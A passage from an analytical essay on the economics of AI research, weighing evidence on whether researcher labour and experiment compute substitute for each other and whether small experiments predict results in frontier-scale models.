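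The check with instrumented wages addresses a different problem. If researchers became more productive, their wages and their compute use might both rise without one causing the other. The economists therefore predicted each firm's relative prices from the general level of skilled wages in its location, which should not depend on how the firm does its research. Both estimates stayed close to the originals. However, local wages predict relative prices much less well once training compute is in the regression. The usual test statistic for the strength of such a predictor falls from 125 to 9.9, just below the minimum of 10 that economists often use.

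All these estimates come from four firms, and none of the published checks uses a separate measurement of experiment compute. The frontier-relative estimate stays stable when the sample or the wages change, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because the number of experiments is still assumed to be constant.

### Allowing for better algorithms

Using the adjusted compute prices is the only change that moves the total estimate below 1, to 0.89, which would mean that labour and compute are no longer substitutes under either measure. The paper calls these results qualitatively similar to the main ones, but an estimate about one standard error below 1 does not support a claim that the two inputs are substitutes.

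The adjustment seems to come from a discussion of the early results, in which readers raised Davidson's argument that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If so, the cost of experiments on models of a given capability has fallen much faster than the rental price of a GPU. The economists re-estimated the total measure, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, and got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. The same figures appear in the paper's table, so this is very probably the same calculation.

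But the re-estimate changed only half of the equation. If efficiency, A, multiplies the compute that goes into research, a laboratory buys an effective amount AK at a price of r/A per unit. The condition for the cheapest mix is then

ln(AK/H) = σ ln(wA/r) + constant

The economists regressed ln(K/H) on ln(wA/r), which includes A in the price but not in the quantity. They therefore counted how much A lowered the price of compute but not the extra experiments it allowed, which made laboratories look less responsive to price than they were.

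The size of the error is easy to approximate if prices and efficiency follow steady trends. For σ to fall from 2.58 to 0.89, the adjusted price of compute must have fallen about 2.9 times as fast as the unadjusted price, so better algorithms account for about 65% of the adjusted fall. Adding the same improvement to the quantity of compute raises σ by about 0.65, to roughly 1.5. Labour and compute are then substitutes again, though weaker ones than in the main estimate.

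The spending rule from the previous section still gives a σ above 1, because adjusting for better algorithms lowers the price of compute but doesn't change the compute bill or the wage bill. So 0.89 is not good evidence that the total measure also implies a bottleneck. The same adjustment barely changes the frontier-relative estimate, because the efficiency gains cancel out.

### Randomised budgets for researchers

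Researchers could avoid many of these problems by running randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress, although they note that this would be expensive. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials to estimate σ. Such a trial would not need data on wages or chip prices, or the assumption that laboratories minimise research costs. Hiring difficulties would not matter either, because the laboratory would assign people to teams at random.

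A trial of this kind would estimate σ, but on its own it could not show which measure is right. All the teams would be working at the same time, so the largest training run, and therefore T, would be the same for all of them. Doubling a team's compute would then also double the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, so the two measures would make the same predictions.

To estimate δ, the trial would also have to vary the size of the models the research is meant to improve. For example, a laboratory could ask some teams to improve a model trained with 10^22 FLOP and others to improve one trained with 10^24 FLOP. If both groups needed the same experiment compute to make equal progress, δ would be close to 0. If the second group needed 100 times as much, δ would be close to 1. Repeating the original trial every year or two as the largest run grew would give similar information more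 slowly.

In 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-author Whitfill proposed two experiments that would together cover both measures. One would randomly allocate compute budgets to researchers and measure how much each budget affected the innovations they found. The other would test how well algorithms developed in small training runs carry over to large ones. The second is more relevant to the dispute over the two measures, because if results carry over easily, laboratories can keep their experiments small as their models grow. But Ho and Whitfill point out that testing an algorithm at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

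### AI agents as a cheaper substitute

Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. A laboratory can't easily hire 50 similar researchers for a month and assign them to different budgets, but it can start 50 copies of an AI agent. Suitable test environments now exist, such as *RSIGym* (2026), in which an AI agent does research with a fixed budget. Everything the agent does, including generating data and training and evaluating models, draws on that budget. When the budget runs out, the environment stops even a training run in progress. Experimenters can change the total budget while keeping the rest of the set-up the same.

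Varying that one budget would show how an agent's results improve with resources, but not how easily labour replaces compute. To estimate σ, experimenters would also need to vary the number of agents, or how long each can think, separately from the compute available for training models.

*RSI Arena* (2026) shows why the compute budgets need to be assigned at random. It gave ten AI agents up to 1,000 GPU-hours each to train a model. The agents were different AI systems that chose for themselves how much to use, and a better researcher may need fewer experiments. The study found no sign that agents using more compute did better. GPU-hours had a correlation of −0.21 with people's ratings of the finished models and −0.01 with progress on benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000.

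*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared repeated runs of the same agent with the same underlying model. Runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. Differences between agents cannot explain this correlation, but the extra compute may not have caused the better scores, because an agent whose search is going well may choose to continue. Assigning the amount of compute at random would have ruled out both explanations.

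Results from agents might not carry over to human researchers, who may be better or worse at choosing which experiments to run. This matters less for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, which are about automated researchers. Scale is a more serious limitation. If the agents work only on small models, a trial can estimate σ at that size but cannot estimate δ.

### Asking research managers

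The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both.

Under the CES function, the three answers are enough to show whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. The product of the two separate gains equals the gain from doubling both if σ is 1, is larger if σ is above 1 (substitutes), and is smaller if σ is below 1 (complements). For example, suppose managers expect to go 1.3 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.4 times as fast with twice the compute, and twice as fast with both. The product is 1.82, which is less than 2, so the inputs are complements. The test works for any weight on compute, and it still works if some of the extra effort goes into duplicated work.

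The effect of doubling an input depends only weakly on σ. If researchers and compute start with equal weight, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 46% with a σ of 2 and by 33% with a σ of 0.5. Managers would have to estimate their own counterfactual progress to within a few percentage points for their answers to distinguish strong substitutes from strong complements.

A larger change would easily separate high and low values of σ, but managers have no experience of one. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* describes interviews that asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in research labour. With equal weights and unchanged compute, the CES function implies about 240 times as much research effort if σ is 2, but less than twice as much if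 σ is 0.5. Their answers suggested that experiment compute was a likely bottleneck, which fits a low σ better than a high one. But five people's expectations about a situation nobody has seen are weak evidence for any particular value of σ.

Like the randomised trial, these questions are about σ and don't show which measure is right. A survey could address that by also asking how much progress would slow if the laboratory's largest training run became ten times bigger while its researchers and experiment compute stayed the same. Progress would not slow under the total measure, but under the frontier-relative measure it would slow as much as if the researchers had lost nine tenths of their experiment compute.

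## Has the number of near-frontier experiments fallen, and did progress slow with it?

Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, because they had only one report of how one company divided its compute. Better figures have since appeared for a few developers, and in all of them experiments take far more compute than final training runs. These figures begin in 2024, so they cannot show directly whether near-frontier experiments became scarcer over the past decade. That has to be inferred by comparing the growth of training runs with the growth of available compute, and the answer is different for the whole world than for a single leading laboratory.

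History offers a rough test of the frontier-relative measure. If near-frontier experiments limit research and laboratories can now run fewer of them, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

### How developers divide their research compute

The two conflicting splits for OpenAI in 2024 both start from figures, some of them projections, that the company gave investors that September. OpenAI put its annual compute costs at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the ratio Whitfill and Wu used. But the $1 billion was an amortised cost, meaning OpenAI had spread a larger bill over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years and doubled the figure. Since outsiders don't know what OpenAI counted as training, Epoch AI combined the two categories into $5 billion of research and development and estimated the cost of the final runs separately.

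The final runs of released models cost only about $500 million, so some $2.5 billion of the "training" budget must have paid for other work. This accounts for most of the gap between the two splits. The estimate for final runs is rough, but errors in it are unlikely to reverse the result. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive of the models, and Epoch AI's highest estimates for its run are 100,000 chips, 165 days and $3 per chip-hour. At those values, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research and development budget.

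Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. Cheryl Wu is an author of both this paper and the panel study.

The most direct measurement comes from a much smaller developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) records the GPU-hours used to develop Olmo 3, the institute's family of open models. Final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours, while other development work, including failed runs and comparisons, took 6.85 million.

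| Developer | Period or project | Share of research compute in final runs | Experiment compute per unit of final-run compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 17.8% | 4.6 |

The last column corresponds to K/T, which Whitfill and Wu set at one third. OpenAI's value in that column differs from theirs by a factor of almost 30. The earlier algebra showed that a wrong level doesn't harm their estimates if the ratio never changed, so we need to know how the ratio changed.

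Another problem is that the first three ratios are based on dollars and the fourth on GPU-hours, while both measures of compute are in FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that chips spend more time idle during research, as jobs fail or researchers debug them. If experiments got half as many FLOP per dollar as final runs, OpenAI's ratio would drop from 9.4 to 4.7. Morrison and colleagues conclude that counting FLOP would make development's share of compute look even larger, but lower utilisation during development would have the opposite effect.

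Olmo 3 also shows that the institute's experiment compute has grown relative to its final training runs. In an earlier study of the institute's models, development took about half of all compute, or one unit for each unit of final training. By Olmo 3, the ratio had risen to 4.6. Part of the increase came from new stages of training. The earlier study concentrated on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, whereas Olmo 3 also went through several rounds of post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. But the ratio also rose for pretraining alone, where development took 68.5% of Olmo 3's pretraining compute, or about 2.2 units for each unit of final training.

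The new post-training stages make it harder to define a near-frontier experiment. The specialised post-training for the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 97,000 GPU-hours, roughly 8% of what the whole model required, so researchers could repeat that stage at full size with far less compute than a new model needs. More than 90% of the compute in each post-training stage went to development. A lab that shifts its research from pretraining to post-training can run many more full-size tests on the same chips, even though K/T hasn't changed.

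### The world's chips and one company's chips

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020. The total stock has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year.

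If a constant share of the stock goes to experiments, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run falls by a quarter to a third each year at these rates. The decline could become steeper. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions continue to grow at that pace, growth in the whole stock will slow towards the same rate. If training runs still grew fivefold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments would then halve annually.

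A single laboratory can avoid a fall in its own near-frontier experiments by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Suppose the world has enough compute for 1,000 such experiments a year, spread evenly over ten laboratories. Some years later, it has enough for only 250, but two laboratories each hold 40% of the chips. Each can still run 100 experiments a year, although the world total has fallen by three quarters.

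OpenAI has gained share in this way. Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity, expressed in NVIDIA H100 chips, rose from about 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is about fourfold growth each year, which keeps pace or nearly keeps pace with the 4.4-fold trend in training runs. OpenAI's share could keep rising for a while, because most AI compute probably still goes to uses other than frontier AI, according to Epoch AI, but no company's share can rise forever.

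Some of OpenAI's new capacity went to serving users. Research and development used roughly half of the company's compute in 2025, compared with about 74% of the spending reported for 2024. Applying those shares to the year-end figures gives about 285,000 H100s for research and development at the end of 2024 and 870,000 a year later, a threefold rise. Spending grew 1.8-fold, which implies a similar rise in compute, about 2.7-fold, if each dollar bought about 49% more performance.

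OpenAI's largest known final run did not grow in 2025, so if experiments kept their share of research and development, the company could run roughly three times as many near-frontier experiments at the end of the year as at the start. This estimate covers one company over one year and mixes year-end capacity with annual spending, but it is still hard to reconcile with a constant ratio of experiment compute to the compute used in the largest run.

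The largest training runs may have stopped growing elsewhere too. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024, so the list could easily be missing a larger run.

### Why OpenAI trained a smaller model

When experiments on its largest models become too expensive, a laboratory can do a smaller training run, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller run to a change in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining by doing more post-training.

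OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes this would have taken more time or more experiment compute than the company had, because running a larger model through its training exercises takes more compute. With competitors gaining on it, OpenAI improved a smaller model instead, and GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, including coding.

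If this account is right, it supports part of the case for the frontier-relative measure. The experiments OpenAI needed took more compute with a larger model, so a fixed amount of compute allowed fewer of them. Under the total measure, the model's size would have made no difference.

But the same account undermines Whitfill and Wu's method of estimating σ under that measure, because the method takes the size of the training run as given. OpenAI seems to have chosen a smaller model partly because it could run the experiments for it. A shortage of near-frontier experiments did not hold up progress in this case, since the company could move to a size at which the same compute allowed more of them. Changing the model's size is a third way to adjust, alongside hiring more researchers and buying more chips, and neither of the two production functions includes it.

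The explanation is Epoch AI's inference from public information, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. Epoch AI also did not expect the change to last. By one estimate, compute for this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon match pretraining compute. After that, better results would again require larger runs. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

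The trend also depends on whether the frontier means the largest training runs or the best models. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some of those runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not produce clearly better models. If the best models define the frontier, the size of a near-frontier experiment grew by a factor of less than 1.6 a year, much more slowly than OpenAI's compute.

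### Compute that runs AI researchers

Research compute no longer goes almost entirely to experiments. OpenAI reported in its July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That compute supplies labour, such as writing the code for an experiment, which engineers used to do. Running the experiment still requires separate chips.

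A share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. It may have risen from 0.02% to 2%, for example, which is still small, or from 0.3% to 30%. In the second case, the share left for everything else would have fallen from 99.7% to 70%, and a given amount of research compute would support about 30% fewer near-frontier experiments. Anyone who estimates K from a laboratory's total research compute will increasingly overstate K.

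OpenAI's decision is also weak evidence that it can still use more labour. Chips that run coding agents can't run experiments at the same time, so the company presumably expects the agents to contribute more than the experiments they displace. It would have little reason to expect that if it already had more labour than its experiments could use. But the decision could also make sense with σ near zero, if the agents replace more expensive human work or keep chips from standing idle between experiments.

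### Davidson's argument from the past decade

Davidson argued against the frontier-relative measure in his Forethought note. He wrote that over ten years training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen significantly. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed, and in his view it had not.

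He gave no figures, but the growth rates above show how much slowing to expect. If the world's near-frontier experiments had fallen by a quarter every year for ten years, their number would have dropped about 18-fold. That yearly rate assumes that the chip stock grew as fast throughout the decade as it has recently. With a σ of zero and plenty of researchers, research effort is proportional to the number of experiments. If there is also no loss from duplicated work (λ = 1), the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency should have fallen at least 18-fold.

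People would have noticed a fall that large. If efficiency now triples every year, it would have had to grow almost 400-million-fold a year at the start of the decade. The predicted fall is smaller if experiments duplicate one another, because losing some of them then does less harm. But even with a λ of 0.5, the earlier rate would have been about 100-fold a year, still far above most estimates. Even with poor data, Davidson's point is a convincing argument against a strict bottleneck in the world's total number of near-frontier experiments.

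The argument is weaker if each laboratory depends mainly on its own experiments. A firm that spends 100 times as much on its largest model can still run as many near-frontier experiments as before if it also spends 100 times as much on experiments. The fall in the world total would then reflect the growing number of chips owned by organisations too small to compete at the frontier.

Whether to count experiments by firm or worldwide depends on how much laboratories learn from one another. If they keep their methods secret instead of publishing them, they have to repeat one another's work. Denain and Wu reasoned that if followers can learn easily from the leaders, they should need fewer experiments and devote more of their compute to final runs. MiniMax's share for final runs, 22.6%, fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's. Without the training of its Hailuo video models,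 MiniMax's share also falls to about 12%, although that is a lower bound because the research spending on those models remains in the total. The allocation data therefore do not show whether experiments should be counted by firm or worldwide.

A steady number of experiments per firm would not remove the whole difficulty. Dividing the equation for algorithmic progress by A gives its growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ

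If σ is zero and a firm always runs the same number of near-frontier experiments, F stays constant. Progress must then slow as algorithms improve, unless φ is at least 1, meaning that a given amount of research yields at least as large a percentage gain however good the algorithms already are. Even with a φ of 0.9, the growth rate should fall to a third of its original value by the time algorithms are about 59,000 times as efficient, which is the gain from ten years of threefold annual improvement. Efficiency would then grow by about 44% a year instead of tripling.

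Cunningham and colleagues note that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research. Studies of software and AI suggest the same, but they measure research effort by inputs that were growing, and whether those inputs are the right measure is in dispute. A constant number of near-frontier experiments is consistent with steady progress only if AI is an exception, extra researchers helped a good deal, or laboratories learned to get more from experiments of a given relative size.

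### Whether algorithmic progress has in fact been steady

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to reveal a moderate slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of threefold progress a year for pretraining, and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for all stages of training. These estimates differ in method and in what they cover, so the tenfold estimate being the newest doesn't establish that progress accelerated.

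The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's best guess, from a 2026 article for Epoch AI, and he gave an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. The error bars on the pretraining estimates he collected run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The range is wide partly because developers rarely disclose training compute and benchmarks become too easy to track progress for long. Another reason is that the usual statistical models treat all laboratories as equally good at any given time. Whitfill has argued that without this assumption, progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's own estimates.

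Measured progress may also not reflect the speed of discovery, because some improvements help large models more than small ones, so their benefit grows as training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data.

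On this account, efficiency could keep rising for years with hardly any new discoveries, as developers apply a few old ones at larger scales. Measured progress could then stay steady despite a real shortage of useful experiments, which would make Davidson's argument much weaker. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments behind it used at most 10^18 FLOP. Ho also thinks better training data explains a large part of recent progress, partly because capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

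Both measures predict continued progress in that year, so the progress itself does not show which is right. When experiment compute grows and the largest run does not, the total measure and the frontier-relative measure rise at the same rate. They differ for earlier years, when training runs were growing quickly. If the frontier-relative measure is right, progress should have accelerated once runs stopped growing, because laboratories could run many more useful experiments. If the total measure is right, there is no reason to expect such a change. An estimate with a range of 2 to 50 is too wide to show whether this happened, and the new reasoning methods, which arrived at about the same time, could also explain an acceleration.

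### Eight orders of magnitude

The growth of research inputs since 2012 is also a problem for anyone who combines the total measure with a low σ. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom that year. The number of people working at the frontier has grown by roughly three or four orders of magnitude, so compute per researcher has risen about 10,000- to 100,000-fold.

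For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the CES function links this ratio to the budget:

rK/(wH) = γ/(1 − γ) · (K/H)^ρ

Epoch AI borrowed a σ of 0.7 from manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, spending on compute relative to wages should fall to a fortieth of its former level if compute per researcher grows 10,000-fold, and to a hundredth if it grows 100,000-fold. Compute would be so plentiful that laboratories would have little use for more. But they have been devoting a growing share of their budgets to it.

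This conclusion doesn't follow if compute was so scarce in 2012 that it still isn't abundant today. But in that case, an extra researcher in 2012 would have added almost nothing, and a lab should have spent about a hundred dollars on chips for every dollar on salaries.

The rise in spending is the evidence against a low σ. Growth in quantities alone would prove little, since compute also became far cheaper. The argument is therefore a cruder version, over a longer period, of the comparison that gave Whitfill and Wu a σ of 2.58 under the total measure. It covers a very wide range of input ratios, so errors of a factor of two or three are less likely to explain the result.

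The frontier-relative measure avoids this problem because the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown by anywhere near eight orders of magnitude. If the number of these experiments at a leading laboratory stayed roughly constant while its effective labour grew by one or two orders of magnitude, labour became the more plentiful input. The table shows what the CES function then implies for a ρ of −0.4, starting from equal weights.

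| Growth in labour per near-frontier experiment | Research effort | Further gain possible from labour alone | Compute bill relative to wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1 | × 5.7 | 1 |
| × 10 | 2.4 | × 2.3 | 2.5 |
| × 100 | 3.9 | × 1.4 | 6.3 |

Spending on compute grows relative to wages, as it has in practice, and researchers remain useful. In the second row, labour would account for about 28% of spending, close to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The agreement is partly luck, because the starting weights are arbitrary, but it shows that a low σ can fit laboratories' budgets if experiments have to grow with the frontier.

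The frontier-relative measure can account for rising compute budgets, but it makes steady progress harder to explain. In the table, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort less than fourfold, so most of the growth in algorithmic efficiency would have to come from a barely increasing amount of research.

### A laboratory of slow researchers

A thought experiment tests the frontier-relative measure without relying on historical data. In it, a laboratory has all of OpenAI's chips, but its researchers think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's, and the best of them is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This laboratory would surely make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. If so, one might expect researchers who think ten times faster and are all as good as the best to speed up progress by a similar factor. It would be a strange coincidence if the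 benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

If experiments are a bottleneck, cutting labour slows research more than adding labour by the same factor speeds it up. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, cutting labour to a tenth makes research about four times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes research only 2.4 times faster. If σ were zero and the inputs were in balance, the cut would make research ten times slower and the increase would have no effect.

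A defender of the frontier-relative measure can reply that the slow laboratory's staff would not have time to code all the experiments its chips could run, so they would have no reason to ask for more compute. Real researchers, by contrast, constantly ask for more compute, and companies pay very high salaries for talent, so both compute and talent are evidently valuable now.

The apparent coincidence also has an economic explanation. A laboratory that minimises its costs does not buy compute for experiments its researchers have no time to run, or hire researchers who would wait for chips. If researchers and compute are strong complements, it will choose amounts that roughly match, so we would expect real laboratories to be near the point where extra labour stops helping much. The slow laboratory is out of balance only because the thought experiment changes its staff but not its number of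 chips.

One problem with this reply is that if near-frontier experiments and labour are strict complements, more compute would be almost worthless to the slow laboratory, which is hard to believe. Its staff could use the compute to automate a search through many model designs, or run every test at full size instead of extrapolating. Biological evolution is an extreme example, since it produced intelligence through an enormous number of trials with no researchers. Compute can apparently substitute for thought to some extent, even when people use it crudely.

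That would suggest a function that treats the two inputs differently. Extra compute would always help, because researchers can run larger experiments or more of them, while the gain from extra labour would level off once they had designed their experiments as well as possible. A CES function cannot represent this, since it treats a shortage of labour the same way as a shortage of compute. But if the ceiling on the gain from labour does not depend on compute, the alternative function has the awkward implication that a laboratory that keeps expanding both together would eventually gain nothing from hiring more researchers.

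In a small survey that Davidson mentions in his Forethought note, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, even infinite labour would speed up progress by slightly less than that.

The guesses could be wrong, and they concern the quality of researchers, which may affect progress differently than the number of researchers does. Better researchers may choose more informative experiments or draw reliable conclusions from smaller ones. In the frontier-relative formula, that would raise x, the gain from extrapolation, so each laboratory could run more useful experiments on the same chips. Progress could then speed up considerably even if σ were close to zero.

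## Do small experiments show what will work in the largest models?

Small experiments are fairly reliable for finding which of two options will work better in a model that takes tens of times more compute to train. They are less reliable for predicting how much an improvement will help the larger model, and they can miss ideas that help only at scale. The public tests use far less compute than the largest training runs, so how well results carry over to the frontier is still partly guesswork.

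The right measure of compute depends on the answer. If experiments of a fixed size stay informative as models grow, the right measure is total compute, which corresponds to a scale exponent (δ) of 0. Frontier-relative compute (δ = 1) is the right measure if useful experiments have to grow as fast as the largest model.

Researchers may use a small experiment to learn whether a new idea works at all, whether it beats the alternatives, or how much compute it will save. Suppose idea A saves 40% of the compute in a small model and idea B saves 20%, so researchers choose A. If A saves 10% in a large model and B saves 5%, they chose the right idea, but the small experiment overstated its savings fourfold. If A saves nothing in a large model and B still saves 20%, they should have chosen B.

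### Improvements that are worth more in larger models

Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab looked for improvements that matter only at scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, calls an improvement compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts until a model uses a lot of compute, and compute-independent if it also helps small models.

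The group traced which changes lasted through successive generations of GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek models. It then tested several of them in a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For each change, the group estimated how much more compute the model would have needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, without that change. Three compute-independent changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The group credits the transformer with a reduction of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent changes account for perhaps 99% of the historical gains.

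These experiments are weak evidence that big gains require big experiments. The group tested only one size of model, so it couldn't measure how a gain changes with size, and it relied on other papers for much of its classification. FlashAttention, one of the changes behind the 3.5-fold gain, does the same calculation faster, so it saves chip time but no FLOP.

Multi-query attention, which the XLab group uses as an example of a compute-dependent change, reduces the memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, small models had memory to spare, so its value was easy to overlook. The group found no gain from it in training. But an engineer can calculate the memory saving for a large model without training one, and then only has to test whether the model's quality suffers.

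To measure how a gain changes with scale, researchers need to train models of several sizes. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs over a similar range. Their fitted curves imply that a modern transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP using about 1/7 of the compute, one trained with 10^19 FLOP using about 1/50, and one trained with 10^22 FLOP using about 1/340. Removing four improvements made since 2017 barely changed the slope of the transformer's curve, so those improvements are worth about the same in small and large models.

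The latest version of the paper estimates the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure of 20,000-fold came from an earlier version and a larger run. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain may be only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. If these figures are right, people who train small models have seen much slower progress than people who train large ones.

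The larger total is very sensitive to the fitted slopes. If the difference between the transformer's slope and the LSTM's were 25% smaller, the 3,360-fold gain would fall to roughly 500-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would rise to roughly 36,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credits the transformer with about 20% of the gains over nine years on a logarithmic scale, compared with 72% in the newer analysis. According to Epoch AI, statistical estimates of this kind tend to assume that an improvement is worth the same at every scale.

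Progress on a fixed target has been faster than the small-scale figure suggests. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of this gain came from the switch from LSTMs. But GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was far larger than the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The 700-fold gain also doesn't measure how much the same changes help a frontier model.

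Even if the gains grow as steeply as the fitted curves imply, researchers may not need large experiments to find them. The transformer already had a sevenfold advantage at 10^16 FLOP, while most of the other changes saved less than a factor of two each. Anyone who compared the two designs in tiny models would have chosen correctly, and testing several sizes would have shown the advantage growing.

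Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips. If their extrapolation is sound, very little compute was enough to identify the most important scale-dependent improvement in their data, though they knew in advance which designs to compare and could draw on years of other people's experience in tuning transformers. If the extrapolation is unsound, the evidence that the transformer's advantage grows so much with scale is also weak.

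### When small experiments mislead

Small experiments have misled AI researchers before. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI concluded from fairly small models that developers should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of training data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers attributed much of the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how to tune models of each size.

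The two rules perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team studied, but the right one's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it is 3.7 times as compute-efficient as the wrong one at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If their formula still held at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run, it would be more than 200 times as efficient.

Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, describes similar disappointments. Epoch AI quotes him saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". He doesn't say how small the misleading runs were. If they used a billionth of GPT-4.5's compute, labs could avoid most of the problem with slightly larger tests, but if they used 1%, avoiding it would take much more compute.

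### Where the best-known architectures came from

A common reply is that researchers didn't need frontier-scale compute to find the most important architectures. They first demonstrated the transformer, multi-query attention and mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each word) in training runs of about 10^19 FLOP. Grok 4's training run used enough compute for 50 million such runs. If researchers can still discover important architectures in runs this small, the number of near-frontier experiments they can run does not limit discovery.

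The reply shows that researchers could make discoveries without the largest runs, but it doesn't show how they learned which discoveries to keep. For every design that worked at 10^19 FLOP and later succeeded at larger scales, many others may have worked equally well at 10^19 FLOP and then failed. People remember the successes, and only larger runs could separate them from the failures.

These discoveries also date from about 2017 to 2019, when 10^19 FLOP was a much larger share of a frontier run than it is now. If the compute used in the largest runs grew 4.4-fold a year in the eight years before Grok 4, 10^19 FLOP was about 0.3% of the largest run in 2017. The history is therefore equally consistent with discoveries taking about 10^19 FLOP or about 0.3% of the compute in a frontier run. Only more recent discoveries could provide the evidence to decide between these, and laboratories now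 publish little about how they make them.

Davidson had argued that researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments, and Josephson takes a middle position in reply. He points out that leading laboratories now describe experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips as small, although these experiments use far more compute than small ones did a few years ago. He thinks these mid-sized runs probably let researchers spot promising ideas without constant frontier runs. If so, useful experiments have grown, but perhaps more slowly than the largest models.

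### Testing whether rankings carry over

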